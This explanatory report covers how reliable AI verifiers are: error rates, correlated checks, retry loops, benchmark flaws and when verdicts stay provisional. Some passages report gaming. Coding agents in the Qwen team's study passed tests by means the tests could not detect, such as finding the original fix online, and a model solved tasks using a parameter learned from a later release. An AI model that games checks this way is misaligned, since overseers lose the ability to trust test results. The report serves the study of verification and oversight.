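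Even this audit did not measure how the verifier handles an agent's own errors, because the wrong cases were correct outputs that had been deliberately changed. In its first full run, the verifier accepted 685 programs written by the model Qwen3.8-Max. A blind review of a sample of these programs would show how many were wrong.

### Testing with the record the verifier will see

A verifier often works from a record of what the producer did, and this record may be shorter in use than in the test. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave seven models full and shortened records of the same agent runs. They shortened the records by presenting several operations as one larger action, showing only the result that a second agent returned, or replacing earlier history with a marker.

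They then took the cases that a verifier had judged correctly from the full record and counted how often it no longer judged them correctly when the record was altered. This happened in 31.0% of cases when actions were combined, 30.9% when delegated work was hidden and 20.3% when history was missing. These percentages leave out cases in which a verdict went from wrong to right, so they are not drops in overall accuracy.

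Verifiers could lose a correct verdict by giving a wrong one or none at all, and their instructions affected which happened more often. When actions were combined, verifiers that judged directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Verifiers that first had to identify evidence and decide whether it was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and none in 24.0%. They lost more correct verdicts in total, but most of their failures were missing verdicts, which would go to a reviewer instead of passing as confident mistakes. They may be the better choice if a person has time to review those cases.

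Restoring the missing parts recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two of the models, restoring the exact record recovered 73.6% to 82.5%, but asking again with the same shortened record also recovered 22.5% to 33.1%, so some of the apparent loss was instability in the verifier. A team that plans to give its verifier shortened records should test the verifier on shortened records and give the full records to the people who label the items.

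### Errors in tests and answer keys

Executable tests are more repeatable than a language model, but they can be consistently wrong. Three human reviewers had already screened each problem in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The review found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

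In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. One problem described a single fault in a routine for finding modular roots, but its tests also covered two others.

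The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI sampled problems that models often fail, where one would expect to find more tests that reject correct work. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500. Epoch AI, whose page *SWE-bench Verified* describes its own use of the benchmark, had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and now rates the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's sample was also poorly suited to finding false acceptances, which are more likely among problems that models pass.

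A model that has seen the answers can have an advantage on flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter, `edit_only`, that its description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software.

Answer keys for mathematics need the same scrutiny. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's very difficult problems. When a strong producer keeps failing the same item, it is worth checking the item for errors before counting the failure against the producer.

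### Trading misses against false alarms

Most verifiers can be made stricter, for example by raising the score that an item needs to pass. This usually reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections. Suppose the verifier in the worked example also had a lenient and a strict setting, with these invented rates:

| Setting | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Wrong items accepted | Right items rejected |
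|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 3% | 100 | 24 |
| Original | 30% | 10% | 60 | 80 |
| Strict | 10% | 30% | 20 | 240 |

Moving from the original to the strict setting stops 40 more wrong items but rejects 160 more right ones, or four for each wrong item stopped. The move pays only if a false acceptance costs more than four times as much as a false rejection. In general, if the false acceptance rate falls by Δ*a* and the false rejection rate rises by Δ*r*, being stricter pays when

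cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection > (1 − *e*)Δ*r* / (*e*Δ*a*)

where *e* is the producer's error rate. If that rate fell from 20% to 5%, the strict setting would reject 19 more right items for each extra wrong item it stopped. The best setting can therefore change even when the verifier's own rates stay the same.

Li and colleagues tested 1,200 cases, and two of the false acceptances show the same trade-off. In both, the spoiled output differed from the correct one by a single unit, which was within the permitted tolerance. A tighter tolerance would have caught both errors, but it could also have rejected correct programs whose results differed only because of rounding.

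A better verifier can reduce both kinds of error. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, either the one-sentence prompt or detailed instructions. With the detailed instructions, it found 61.0% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, up from 28.8% with the one-sentence prompt, and a smaller share of its flags were false. It had the same tools both times but wrote scripts to check the papers only when it had the detailed instructions.

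### When a measured rate expires

Those two prompts show that changing a verifier's instructions can make its old error rates useless, even when the model stays the same. Changing the task can have a similar effect. With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 18% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning, probably in part because it knew the machine learning literature better.

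A verifier's error rates can also change with the producer. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that models trained to judge a coding agent's progress can be sensitive to changes in the agent's model or the software that runs it. The problem is more serious if developers use the verifier's verdicts to train the producer, since training then rewards any mistake that the verifier accepts.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that checking the work of coding agents has become harder than producing it. Users cannot state everything they want in advance, so every verifier checks a substitute for what they intend. Training then widens the gap between the substitute and the intention, as the agent learns to satisfy the substitute. The paper concludes that no fixed verifier can remain effective as the agent improves, and that developers must keep rebuilding the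 verifier and the agent together.

Its experiments give some support for this. Coding agents learned to pass tests in ways the tests could not detect, such as finding the original fix online. After the team added a quality check on training tasks and began monitoring the agents' actions, the rate of cheating solutions across three benchmarks fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate of honest solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Before the change, someone who looked only at test results would have mistaken many of the cheating runs for real successes.

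Trębacz and colleagues' view that reviewing code is easier than writing it describes how to show that a change is wrong. Showing that a change is right means ruling out every important fault, so their view need not conflict with the broader claim that checking is now harder. The Qwen team's argument is strongest for a verifier used in training, because a producer that never receives the verdicts cannot learn from them, although its next version may still make different mistakes.

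Teams can detect a change in the verifier with little effort by rerunning it on items they have already labelled. To measure how often it is wrong about a new producer's work, they need to label some of that work, because the old items contain only the old producer's mistakes.

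## How errors pass through chains and loops of checks

Most systems run several checks, let the producer try again after a rejection, or hand accepted work to other agents. How many wrong items such a system releases depends both on each verifier's error rates and on whether mistakes at different points fall on the same items.

### Several checks in a row

Suppose an item must pass all *k* checks in a chain. In the running example, 800 of the 1,000 items are right, and each check accepts 90% of right items and 30% of wrong ones. If the checks err independently, 800 × 0.9ᵏ right items and 200 × 0.3ᵏ wrong items pass all of them. One check lets through 780 items, of which 60 (7.7%) are wrong. Two let through 666, of which 18 (2.7%) are wrong, and three let through about 589, of which about 5 (0.9%) are wrong.

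Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an item is right by the same factor:

odds after *k* checks = initial odds × ((1 − *r*) / *a*)ᵏ

In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1 and rise with each check, to 12 to 1, 36 to 1 and then 108 to 1. On this reasoning, a team could reach almost any reliability by adding checks, although three checks would also reject 217 of the 800 right items.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. It means that a wrong item that has passed one check is no more likely than any other wrong item to pass the next. This will rarely hold if the same model runs both checks, or if some errors are harder to see than others.

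*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) drops the assumption by giving each wrong item its own chance, α, of passing any one check. A crude slip might have a 1% chance, and a plausible misreading 95%. The false acceptance rate of 30% is the average across all wrong items. The first check removes mostly crude slips, so the wrong items that reach the second check are more likely than average to pass it, and those that reach the third are more likely still.

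To keep the formula simple, assume for now that right items always pass. Let *p* be the share of items that are right before any check, and let *m*ₖ be the average of αᵏ over the wrong items, which is the share of them that pass all *k* checks. Then

reliability after *k* checks = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*ₖ)

where reliability means the share of surviving items that are right. If every wrong item has the same α of 0.3, *m*₂ is 0.09, as under independence. If half of the wrong items have an α of 0 and the other half 0.6, the average is still 0.3 but *m*₂ is 0.18, so twice as many wrong items survive two checks.

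As an example, Han describes the spread of α with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If its parameters are *s* and *t*, a wrong item that has passed *j* checks passes the next one with probability (*s* + *j*) / (*s* + *t* + *j*). The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong item is 1 / (*s* + *t* + 1). In the table, half of the items are wrong at the start, and the average α and the correlation are both 0.3, which gives *s* = 0.7 and *t* ≈ 1.63.

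| Check | Chance that it accepts a wrong item that passed all earlier checks | Reliability predicted under independence | Reliability with correlated verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two predictions agree for a single check, so a team could measure its verifier accurately and still be badly wrong about a chain of checks. After five checks, the true failure rate is about 20 times the rate predicted under independence, and after ten it is about 3,000 times. If the checks were independent, each extra one would divide the number of surviving errors by 3.3, but with this correlation the number of checks eventually has to double to divide them by about three.

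### Errors that no check catches

Some wrong items may pass every check, for instance because the verifier lacks the one fact that would expose them. If these make up a share *c* of the wrong items, *m*ₖ never falls below *c*, and reliability can never exceed

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

Suppose 20 of the 200 wrong items in the running example are like this. Even if the verifier never rejected a right item, an unlimited number of checks would leave 820 items, 20 of them wrong (2.4%). Those checks would multiply the odds that an item is right by ten, about as much as two independent checks would.

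Extra checks can also make the surviving work worse, because each one gives the verifier another chance to reject right items. Han describes a case where half of the items are right and a check accepts, on average, 67% of right items and 30% of wrong ones, with the chances varying from item to item in both groups. Reliability is 69.0% after one check, peaks at 78.7% after five, and falls to 62.3% by the twentieth. If the checks were independent, it would be nearly 100% by then. A long chain rejects most right items eventually and keeps only those items that almost every check accepts, which in this case are rarer among the right items than among the wrong ones.

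The running example shows the same effect in an extreme form. Suppose the 60 wrong items that pass the first check would also pass every later one, while each check rejects 10% of the right items that reach it. A second check then removes 72 right items and no wrong ones, and the share of wrong items among those that pass rises from 7.7% to 8.5%. After ten checks it is 17.7%.

Han also proposes a way to measure the correlation. Testers collect wrong items that the producer itself made, run the verifier twice on each, and compute

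correlation = (share accepted both times − *a*²) / (*a*(1 − *a*))

In the example, both checks would accept about 18 of the 200 wrong items if their verdicts were independent, and about 31 if the verdicts had a correlation of 0.3. If the correlation is high, Han advises adding a different kind of check, such as a model from another family or a tool that brings in outside evidence, instead of more checks of the same kind.

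Two verdicts per item give little information about the ceiling, though. In one simulation, 10% of the wrong items passed every check, and in another the same share passed each check 97% of the time. Long-run reliability was 91% in the first and 100% in the second, yet with five verdicts per item the results looked almost the same. It took 50 verdicts per item to tell them apart.

Han validates the method only on synthetic data. The simulated verdicts follow the kind of distribution the theory assumes, so the tests show that the method can recover numbers built into a simulation, but not that real verifiers behave this way. The theory also treats all checks in a chain as interchangeable, which suits repeated runs of one verifier better than a chain made of a language model, a test suite and a database query.

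### How many votes a panel of judges supplies

Evidence from real models comes from panels, in which several models judge the same item and the majority decides. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

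Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, the result is 2.18. At the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would give at most about 2.6.

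The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than its best member's 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge beat the panel on two similar datasets and on a test in which the judges chose the better of two answers. A team needs labelled items to find out which judge is best, but using the same labels to weight the votes by each judge's measured accuracy raised the panel's result only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

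Unanimous verdicts are the closest match in this experiment to a chain in which every check must accept. The nine judges all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A reviewer who treats a unanimous verdict as settled would therefore miss far more errors than if the judges were independent.

Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. The average correlation between judges from different families was 0.389, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same family, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective number of votes fell to 1.94.

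Part of the correlation may come from the reference labels. When people disagree about a pair, the majority view is not clearly right, and nine models that all reject it may share a defensible reading. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. A bigger limitation is that every task was a short classification or comparison. Judges that examine code or long reports might make more varied mistakes, but Kohli did not test this.

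### Retry loops

A chain of checks releases an item only if every check accepts it, whereas a retry loop lets the producer try again after each rejection and releases the item after a single acceptance. Suppose the producer in the running example is allowed up to five attempts at each item.

If every attempt is independent and has the same 20% chance of being wrong, retrying leaves the error rate among released items at 7.7%, because that is the rate among accepted items in every round. But retrying raises the number of items released from 780 to nearly all 1,000, so the number of wrong ones rises from 60 to 77.

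Now suppose the producer gets the same 200 items wrong every time, perhaps because it has misunderstood something about them, while the verifier judges each attempt independently. The chance that the verifier rejects a wrong item all five times is 0.7⁵, or 17%. It accepts the other 83%, about 166 items, within five attempts, along with practically all of the 800 right ones, so 17.2% of the released items are wrong.

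| Attempt | Wrong items accepted | Right items accepted | Share of this attempt's acceptances that are wrong | Share of all released items that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 42 | 72 | 37% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 29 | 7 | 80% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 21 | 1 | 97% | 16.0% |
| 5 | 14 | 0 | over 99% | 17.2% |

By the third attempt, an acceptance is much more likely to be wrong than right. If the system stores only the final verdict, nobody can tell these late acceptances from items that passed on the first attempt. With no limit on attempts, all 200 wrong items would eventually pass.

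Correlated verdicts weaken a chain of checks, but in a loop they reduce the number of wrong items released. A verifier that always returned the same verdict on the same wrong item would release only the original 60 wrong items. With the correlation of 0.3 from Han's table, about 64% of the 200 wrong items would pass within five attempts, and 13.8% of the released items would be wrong. Rerunning a verifier until it accepts is therefore a bad way to deal with verdicts that vary from run to run, because each run gives a wrong item another chance to pass.

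Real loops fall between these cases, since a producer repeats some errors and repairs others. The verdicts in a loop are not independent either. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model answer 24,998 mathematics problems eight times each and scored the answers with rule-based verifiers. Scoring errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so by the formula Kohli used, the eight verdicts contained about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

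The correlation was strong for answers such as fractions, square roots and intervals, and close to zero where the only complication was a unit or a percent sign. One explanation is that a model tends to write every answer to a problem in the same form, so a rule that misreads that form does so every time. In a retry loop, a right item that the verifier rejects for its form could then fail all five attempts, whereas under the table's assumptions almost every right item gets through. Xin points out that some of the correlation may reflect how hard each problem is.

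### Five rounds of feedback

Jin and colleagues also tested feeding their medical verifiers' verdicts back to the producer. Each of the six models answered 200 questions from each of the five datasets. In every round, a fresh copy of the model judged the current answer, and its verdict and explanation were added to the prompt for the next answer.

After five rounds, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted by the verifier. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. Average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%, so the models also changed some right answers to wrong ones. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because the template asked for "a corrected answer" whether the verifier had accepted or rejected the previous one.

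Verifiers accepted most of the wrong answers in the first round. By the end, they had accepted 87.7% of the initially wrong answers at least once, but only 9 to 15 percentage points of this came from later rounds. These figures imply that verifiers later accepted about half of the wrong answers they had first rejected. That is a substantial share, but if each verdict had been independent, with a 71% chance of accepting a wrong answer, verifiers would have accepted nearly all of the wrong answers by the fifth round.

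When Jin and colleagues replaced the ordinary verifier with MirageCheck, their procedure for rechecking accepted answers, the share of wrong answers accepted at least once fell to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.27%, almost the same as at the start. Better verdicts stopped the loop from doing harm but did not help these models find the right answer. MirageCheck did not help one model, MedGemma, whose false acceptances rose on three of the five datasets.

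Jin and colleagues caution that a related test on two of the datasets is not evidence that every feedback loop makes answers worse. Loops that return outside feedback, such as a failing test, may do better.

### When an accepted error becomes an input

In the loops described so far, an error stays within one item. However, agents often build on each other's work, and later agents then take a verifier's acceptance as a sign that they can rely on the item. Suppose a verifier accepts a revenue table in which one year's figure is wrong. A second agent calculates growth rates from the table, and a third uses them to write a summary. One verifier checks the growth rates against the table and finds the arithmetic correct. Another compares the summary with the growth rates and finds that they match. Both are right about the step they checked, and neither has a reason to consult the company's accounts.

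Small error rates add up quickly when a report draws on many accepted items. In the running example, each accepted item has a 1 in 13 chance of being wrong. If a report uses ten of these items and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (12/13)¹⁰, or 55%.

The error also becomes harder to doubt, because it appears in several places. Suppose three agents each look up the same fact and each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases, so agreement among them is strong evidence. If they all copy the fact from one document that has a 20% chance of being wrong, they always agree, and they are all wrong in 20% of cases. A reader who sees only the three matching answers can't tell which situation produced them. If each agent records where it got its information, the reader can tell, and anyone who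 finds the error can trace the work that depends on it.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) formally defines the end state as *false consensus*, which a group of agents reaches when the spread of a false claim among them rises above a set threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. The duration requirement distinguishes a lasting failure from a mistake that the group soon drops. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), how agents are connected also matters, because an agent that many others read spreads both good and bad information more widely.

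### What happens to errors in groups of agents

A later agent may notice a mistake and remove it, so passing work along does not always multiply errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains built from three models on questions from ten fields. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false content.

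In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. But a separate measure of factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so later agents may have removed or softened some true claims along with the false ones. The scores are also indirect, because they combine a language model's judgement with a measure of how closely each claim resembles a reference fact, and a false claim can closely resemble a true one.

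The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that larger models write more persuasive justifications, which makes other agents more likely to defer to them. According to the paper, groups of large models reach almost total consensus with very little correction, while small models stay more independent. This does not necessarily contradict the results of Jamshidi and colleagues, because a group can remove some of the first agent's errors and still agree on the ones that remain.

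*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of ways to organise agents. It covers 260 combinations of model, task set and design, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. In the "independent" design, several agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the "centralized" design, a coordinating agent divided up the task and reviewed the results before combining them.

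The paper reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not counts of extra wrong answers. On finished tasks, the error rate with several agents was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. In a statistical model that also accounted for factors such as efficiency and the number of tools, the amplification figures had no significant relationship with performance.

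The success rates are more informative about the value of a central review. The centralized design did better than the independent one on five of the six task sets. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, it solved 50.6% of the tasks, compared with 44.4% for independent agents and 52.2% for a single agent. On the sixth set, made up of command-line tasks, the centralized design solved 27.8% and the independent one 35.0%, although each combination attempted only 20 tasks there. The coordinator also planned and assigned the work, so its reviewing may account for only part of the difference.

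The researchers classified the failures using the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in which Cemri and colleagues had earlier identified 14 kinds of failure. Its categories cover faulty specifications, agents that work at cross purposes, and failures of verification. More checking directly addresses only the last.

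## Deciding which verdicts are final and which are provisional

Every verifier makes mistakes, so a system has to act on some verdicts that will turn out to be wrong. Its designers must therefore decide separately whether each kind of verdict is *binding*, meaning that the producer and the surrounding software must obey it now, and whether it is *provisional*, meaning that specified people or evidence can reopen it later.

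A verdict can be both binding and provisional. Suppose a verifier rejects a code change because a test fails. The rejection is binding because the producer cannot merge the change. It is also provisional because an engineer who later finds that the test is faulty can reopen the rejection and release the change. A comment that the producer is free to ignore is not binding, even if nobody ever reconsiders it.

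### Why a producer should not be able to ignore a verdict

Afoud and Wu start from ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using a tool until it decides it has finished. The same model chooses the strategy, takes each step and judges whether the result is good enough. No other component can reject the result, so an agent that is making no progress continues until it runs out of budget. An advisory verifier would change little, because the same model would decide whether to follow its advice.

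In the VReAct design, an ordinary program called the controller enforces every verdict. Each check covers a single step, the way the steps fit together, or the final answer, so the controller can identify which of these to redo after a rejection.

Afoud and Wu tested part of this design with a small model on five questions that each required four linked facts. The versions without checks never answered and kept calling tools until they reached a limit. A version with fixed checks answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The second run of each question repeated the first exactly, so the result amounts to four of the five questions answered correctly. The version with checks also blocked repeated tool calls, which alone may have ended the loops. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that binding verdicts made the difference.

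### Why a verdict should be open to challenge

Another version in the same pilot had the model judge each plan before carrying it out. It rejected all five plans, each time objecting that the plan did not guarantee that two things the agent would look up were the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so no revision could have satisfied the judge, and the system stopped planning. This did no harm here, because runs without a plan gave the right answer 12 times out of 15, while runs with a plan did so once out of 12. But on a task that needed a plan, the judge would have blocked all progress, and the producer could not have pointed out that the demand was impossible.

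A producer can be allowed to challenge a rejection while still being bound by it. The rejection stays in force during the challenge, and someone other than the original verifier decides whether the producer's reasons are good. This only works if the verdict includes something to examine, such as the condition that failed and the evidence for the failure. Challenges also need a limit, because a producer that can argue indefinitely will sometimes win with a bad argument, just as a wrong item will eventually pass if the producer can keep resubmitting it. Designers could require each challenge to include evidence that the verifier has not considered.

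Acceptances need to be open to challenge as well. One question in the pilot started from the birthplace of Ignacio Esparza and asked for the son of the Italian navigator who had explored the east coast of the same continent for England. The agent correctly found the birthplace, Guadalajara in Mexico. At the second step it returned the wrong person, and at the third it built on that mistake and returned James Cook. Every step passed its check, because each result was a name of the right type that appeared in one of the sources. The plan was at fault, because its third step needed a region but its second step produced a person. The complete VReAct design includes a check for this kind of mismatch, but Afoud and Wu have not yet built it. A rejection by that check would discard steps the system had already accepted, so those acceptances would be binding when the agent acted on them but still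 provisional.

### Grounds for keeping a verdict open

One ground for treating a verdict as provisional is that it rests on judgement instead of a decisive test. A crash on a valid input proves that a program is faulty, whereas a model's opinion that a report is well argued could be wrong. Rejections are more often decisive than acceptances, since a single failing input can be enough to prove a fault.

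The verifier's error rate also affects whether a verdict should be final. In the running example, 36% of rejected items are correct, so the producer or a reviewer should have an easy way to reopen a rejection. A low error rate is weak evidence if the producer or the verifier's instructions have changed since it was measured. Agreement between several checks is also a poor reason to make a verdict final if they all relied on the same document.

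If a verdict would trigger an action that is hard to reverse, such as sending a payment, deleting data or publishing a result, the system should hold the item until someone confirms the verdict. Labelling the verdict provisional gives no protection if the action goes ahead anyway. If the action is easy to undo, the system can act at once and correct any mistake afterwards.

Finally, people may disagree about the specification. A verifier can perfectly apply a criterion that the user never wanted. More checks against that criterion will not help, so the verdict should stay provisional until the person who requested the work decides what the criterion should be.

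### Machine-checked proofs and the others

Mathematics sometimes has a decisive test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The other main results depend on expert judgement, and OpenAI warned that some of them could contain errors.

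OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the sign error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

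OpenAI treats the whole collection as provisional. It calls the manuscripts raw research data, records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier versions public. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have directed readers to the more reliable results. The 42% is an average and may not hold in every field. Infobae reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his speciality and found only seven of interest and one formally verified.

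When Lean accepts a proof, the proof almost certainly establishes the statement as written in Lean, but that statement may not be the one mathematicians care about. Suppose someone formalizes a theorem about a whole number and mistakenly assumes that the number is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance after a formal check.

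The risk is greater when the producer also writes the formal statement. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier release of ten results, for which the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. If the model had misunderstood a problem, its translation could have repeated the mistake, and Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Someone who knows the problem has to read the formal statement to rule this out, but doesn't need to read every line of the proof. Until then, the verdict can be final on whether the proof is valid but is provisional on whether it solves the problem.

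### When an accepted item is worth reviewing

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so the only way to confirm an acceptance is to pay for another review. Whether that review is worth paying for depends on how likely the item is to be wrong, how much damage a released error would do, and how often the reviewer makes mistakes. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, includes a separate error measure for people because their judgements can also differ from the ground truth.

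Let *q* be the chance that an accepted item is wrong, and *L* the cost of releasing a wrong item. The reviewer catches a share *d* of wrong items and wrongly flags a share *f* of right ones. A review costs *R*, and a false flag costs *F* in delay and needless repairs. The expected cost per item is then

- without a review: *qL*
- with a review: *R* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *q*)*fF*

The review pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which happens when

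*L* > (*R* + (1 − *q*)*fF*) / (*qd*)

In the running example, 60 of the 780 accepted items (7.7%) are wrong. Suppose a review costs 5, a false flag costs 20, and the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong items but also flags 10% of the right ones. Reviewing all 780 items would cost 3,900, and the 72 false flags would cost another 1,440. The reviewer would catch 48 wrong items at a cost of about 111 each (5,340 / 48), so the review is worthwhile if a released error costs more than that.

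The same reviewer can be worth using on some accepted items and not on others. The table applies the formula to cases from the worked examples in earlier sections.

| Accepted item | Chance that it is wrong | Review pays when a released error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted once, producer errs on 5% of items | 1.7% | 505 |
| Accepted by two independent checks | 2.7% | 321 |
| Accepted by two checks whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 | 4.5% | 192 |
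| Accepted once, producer errs on 20% of items | 7.7% | 111 |
| Accepted on the third attempt, producer repeats its errors | 80% | 8 |

If a released error costs 250, a team that wrongly assumed its two checks were independent would skip a worthwhile review. An item that passed only on its third attempt is worth reviewing in almost any circumstances.

The 80% must be the reviewer's success rate on errors that the verifier missed, which may be harder to spot than the producer's errors in general. If the reviewer caught only 40% of them, the threshold of 111 would double. The formula also assumes that catching an error prevents all the damage it would cause. When people can easily undo a release, *L* is only the damage done before somebody notices the error, so the team can often release the item and leave the verdict provisional.

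### Stopping a run before it finishes

During a long task, a verifier can score the work after every action and stop a hopeless run early, which saves the remaining steps. But each check is another chance to stop a good run by mistake. If a verifier had a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a good run at each of ten steps, independently, it would stop about 40% of good runs.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that limits this risk over a whole run of any length. The rule works with any verifier that returns scores, and it needs a set of finished runs whose final answers people have labelled right or wrong.

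1. On one part of the labelled runs, fit a simple statistical model for each step. It estimates, from the scores so far, the chance *g* that the run will succeed.
2. Convert the estimate into a ratio, *M* = ((1 − *g*) / *g*) × (π / (1 − π)), where π is the share of the labelled runs that succeeded. *M* estimates how many times more likely these scores are in a run that will fail than in one that will succeed. If 80% of runs usually succeed and the scores have lowered the estimate to 50%, *M* is 4.
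3. On the remaining labelled runs, take the successful ones and note the highest *M* that each of them reached. Choose a threshold that few of them crossed, with a margin for the small sample.
4. Stop a new run as soon as its *M* crosses the threshold.

The user sets a limit on the share of successful runs that the rule may stop, and a small acceptable probability that the rule will exceed this limit because the labelled runs were unrepresentative. With both set at 5%, the third step needs at least 59 successful runs. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the labelled ones, so it no longer applies once the producer or the tasks change.

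On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several articles, Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit at 40%. Their rule stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Stopping whenever the verifier's raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of the failing runs but also stopped 60% of the successful ones. A properly calibrated threshold on the raw scores stopped only 12% of the successful runs but caught only 36% of the failing ones.

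The limit applies only to false rejections, so a rule that never stopped a run would satisfy it. Reaching the end does not justify a final acceptance, since 22% of the failing HotpotQA runs also reached the end. Users who worry more about false acceptances can reverse the test to limit those instead.

Stopping runs early also loses some correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the rule saved 16% of the computation, measured by the amount of text the model generated, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%. The alternatives needed more than 98% of the computation to do about as well. If a system saved the state of each stopped run, a reviewer could resume it, so the stop would be binding but provisional.

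### Split votes and unanimous ones

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when a limited number of checks should go to answers that won only a narrow majority of agents' votes. In its model, nine agents each answer yes or no and normally err 20% of the time, independently of one another. In 10% of cases they share a flaw, such as a misleading source, which raises their error rate to 80% or 90%. A verifier with a 2% error rate can replace the majority's answer, but it can check only about a quarter of the cases.

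| Agents' error rate when they share a flaw | Final error, no checks | Final error, checking 5–4 and 6–3 votes | Final error, checking at random | Final error, checking by expected gain | Unanimous votes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% | 24.3% |

With either flaw, the best policy is to start with the vote splits that have the highest expected gain. Expected gain is the chance that the majority is wrong minus the chance that the verifier is wrong. This means checking the close votes when the flaw is milder and starting with the unanimous votes when it is more severe. With the severe flaw, checking the close votes is worse than choosing cases at random, because the agents often agree on the same wrong answer and nearly a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong.

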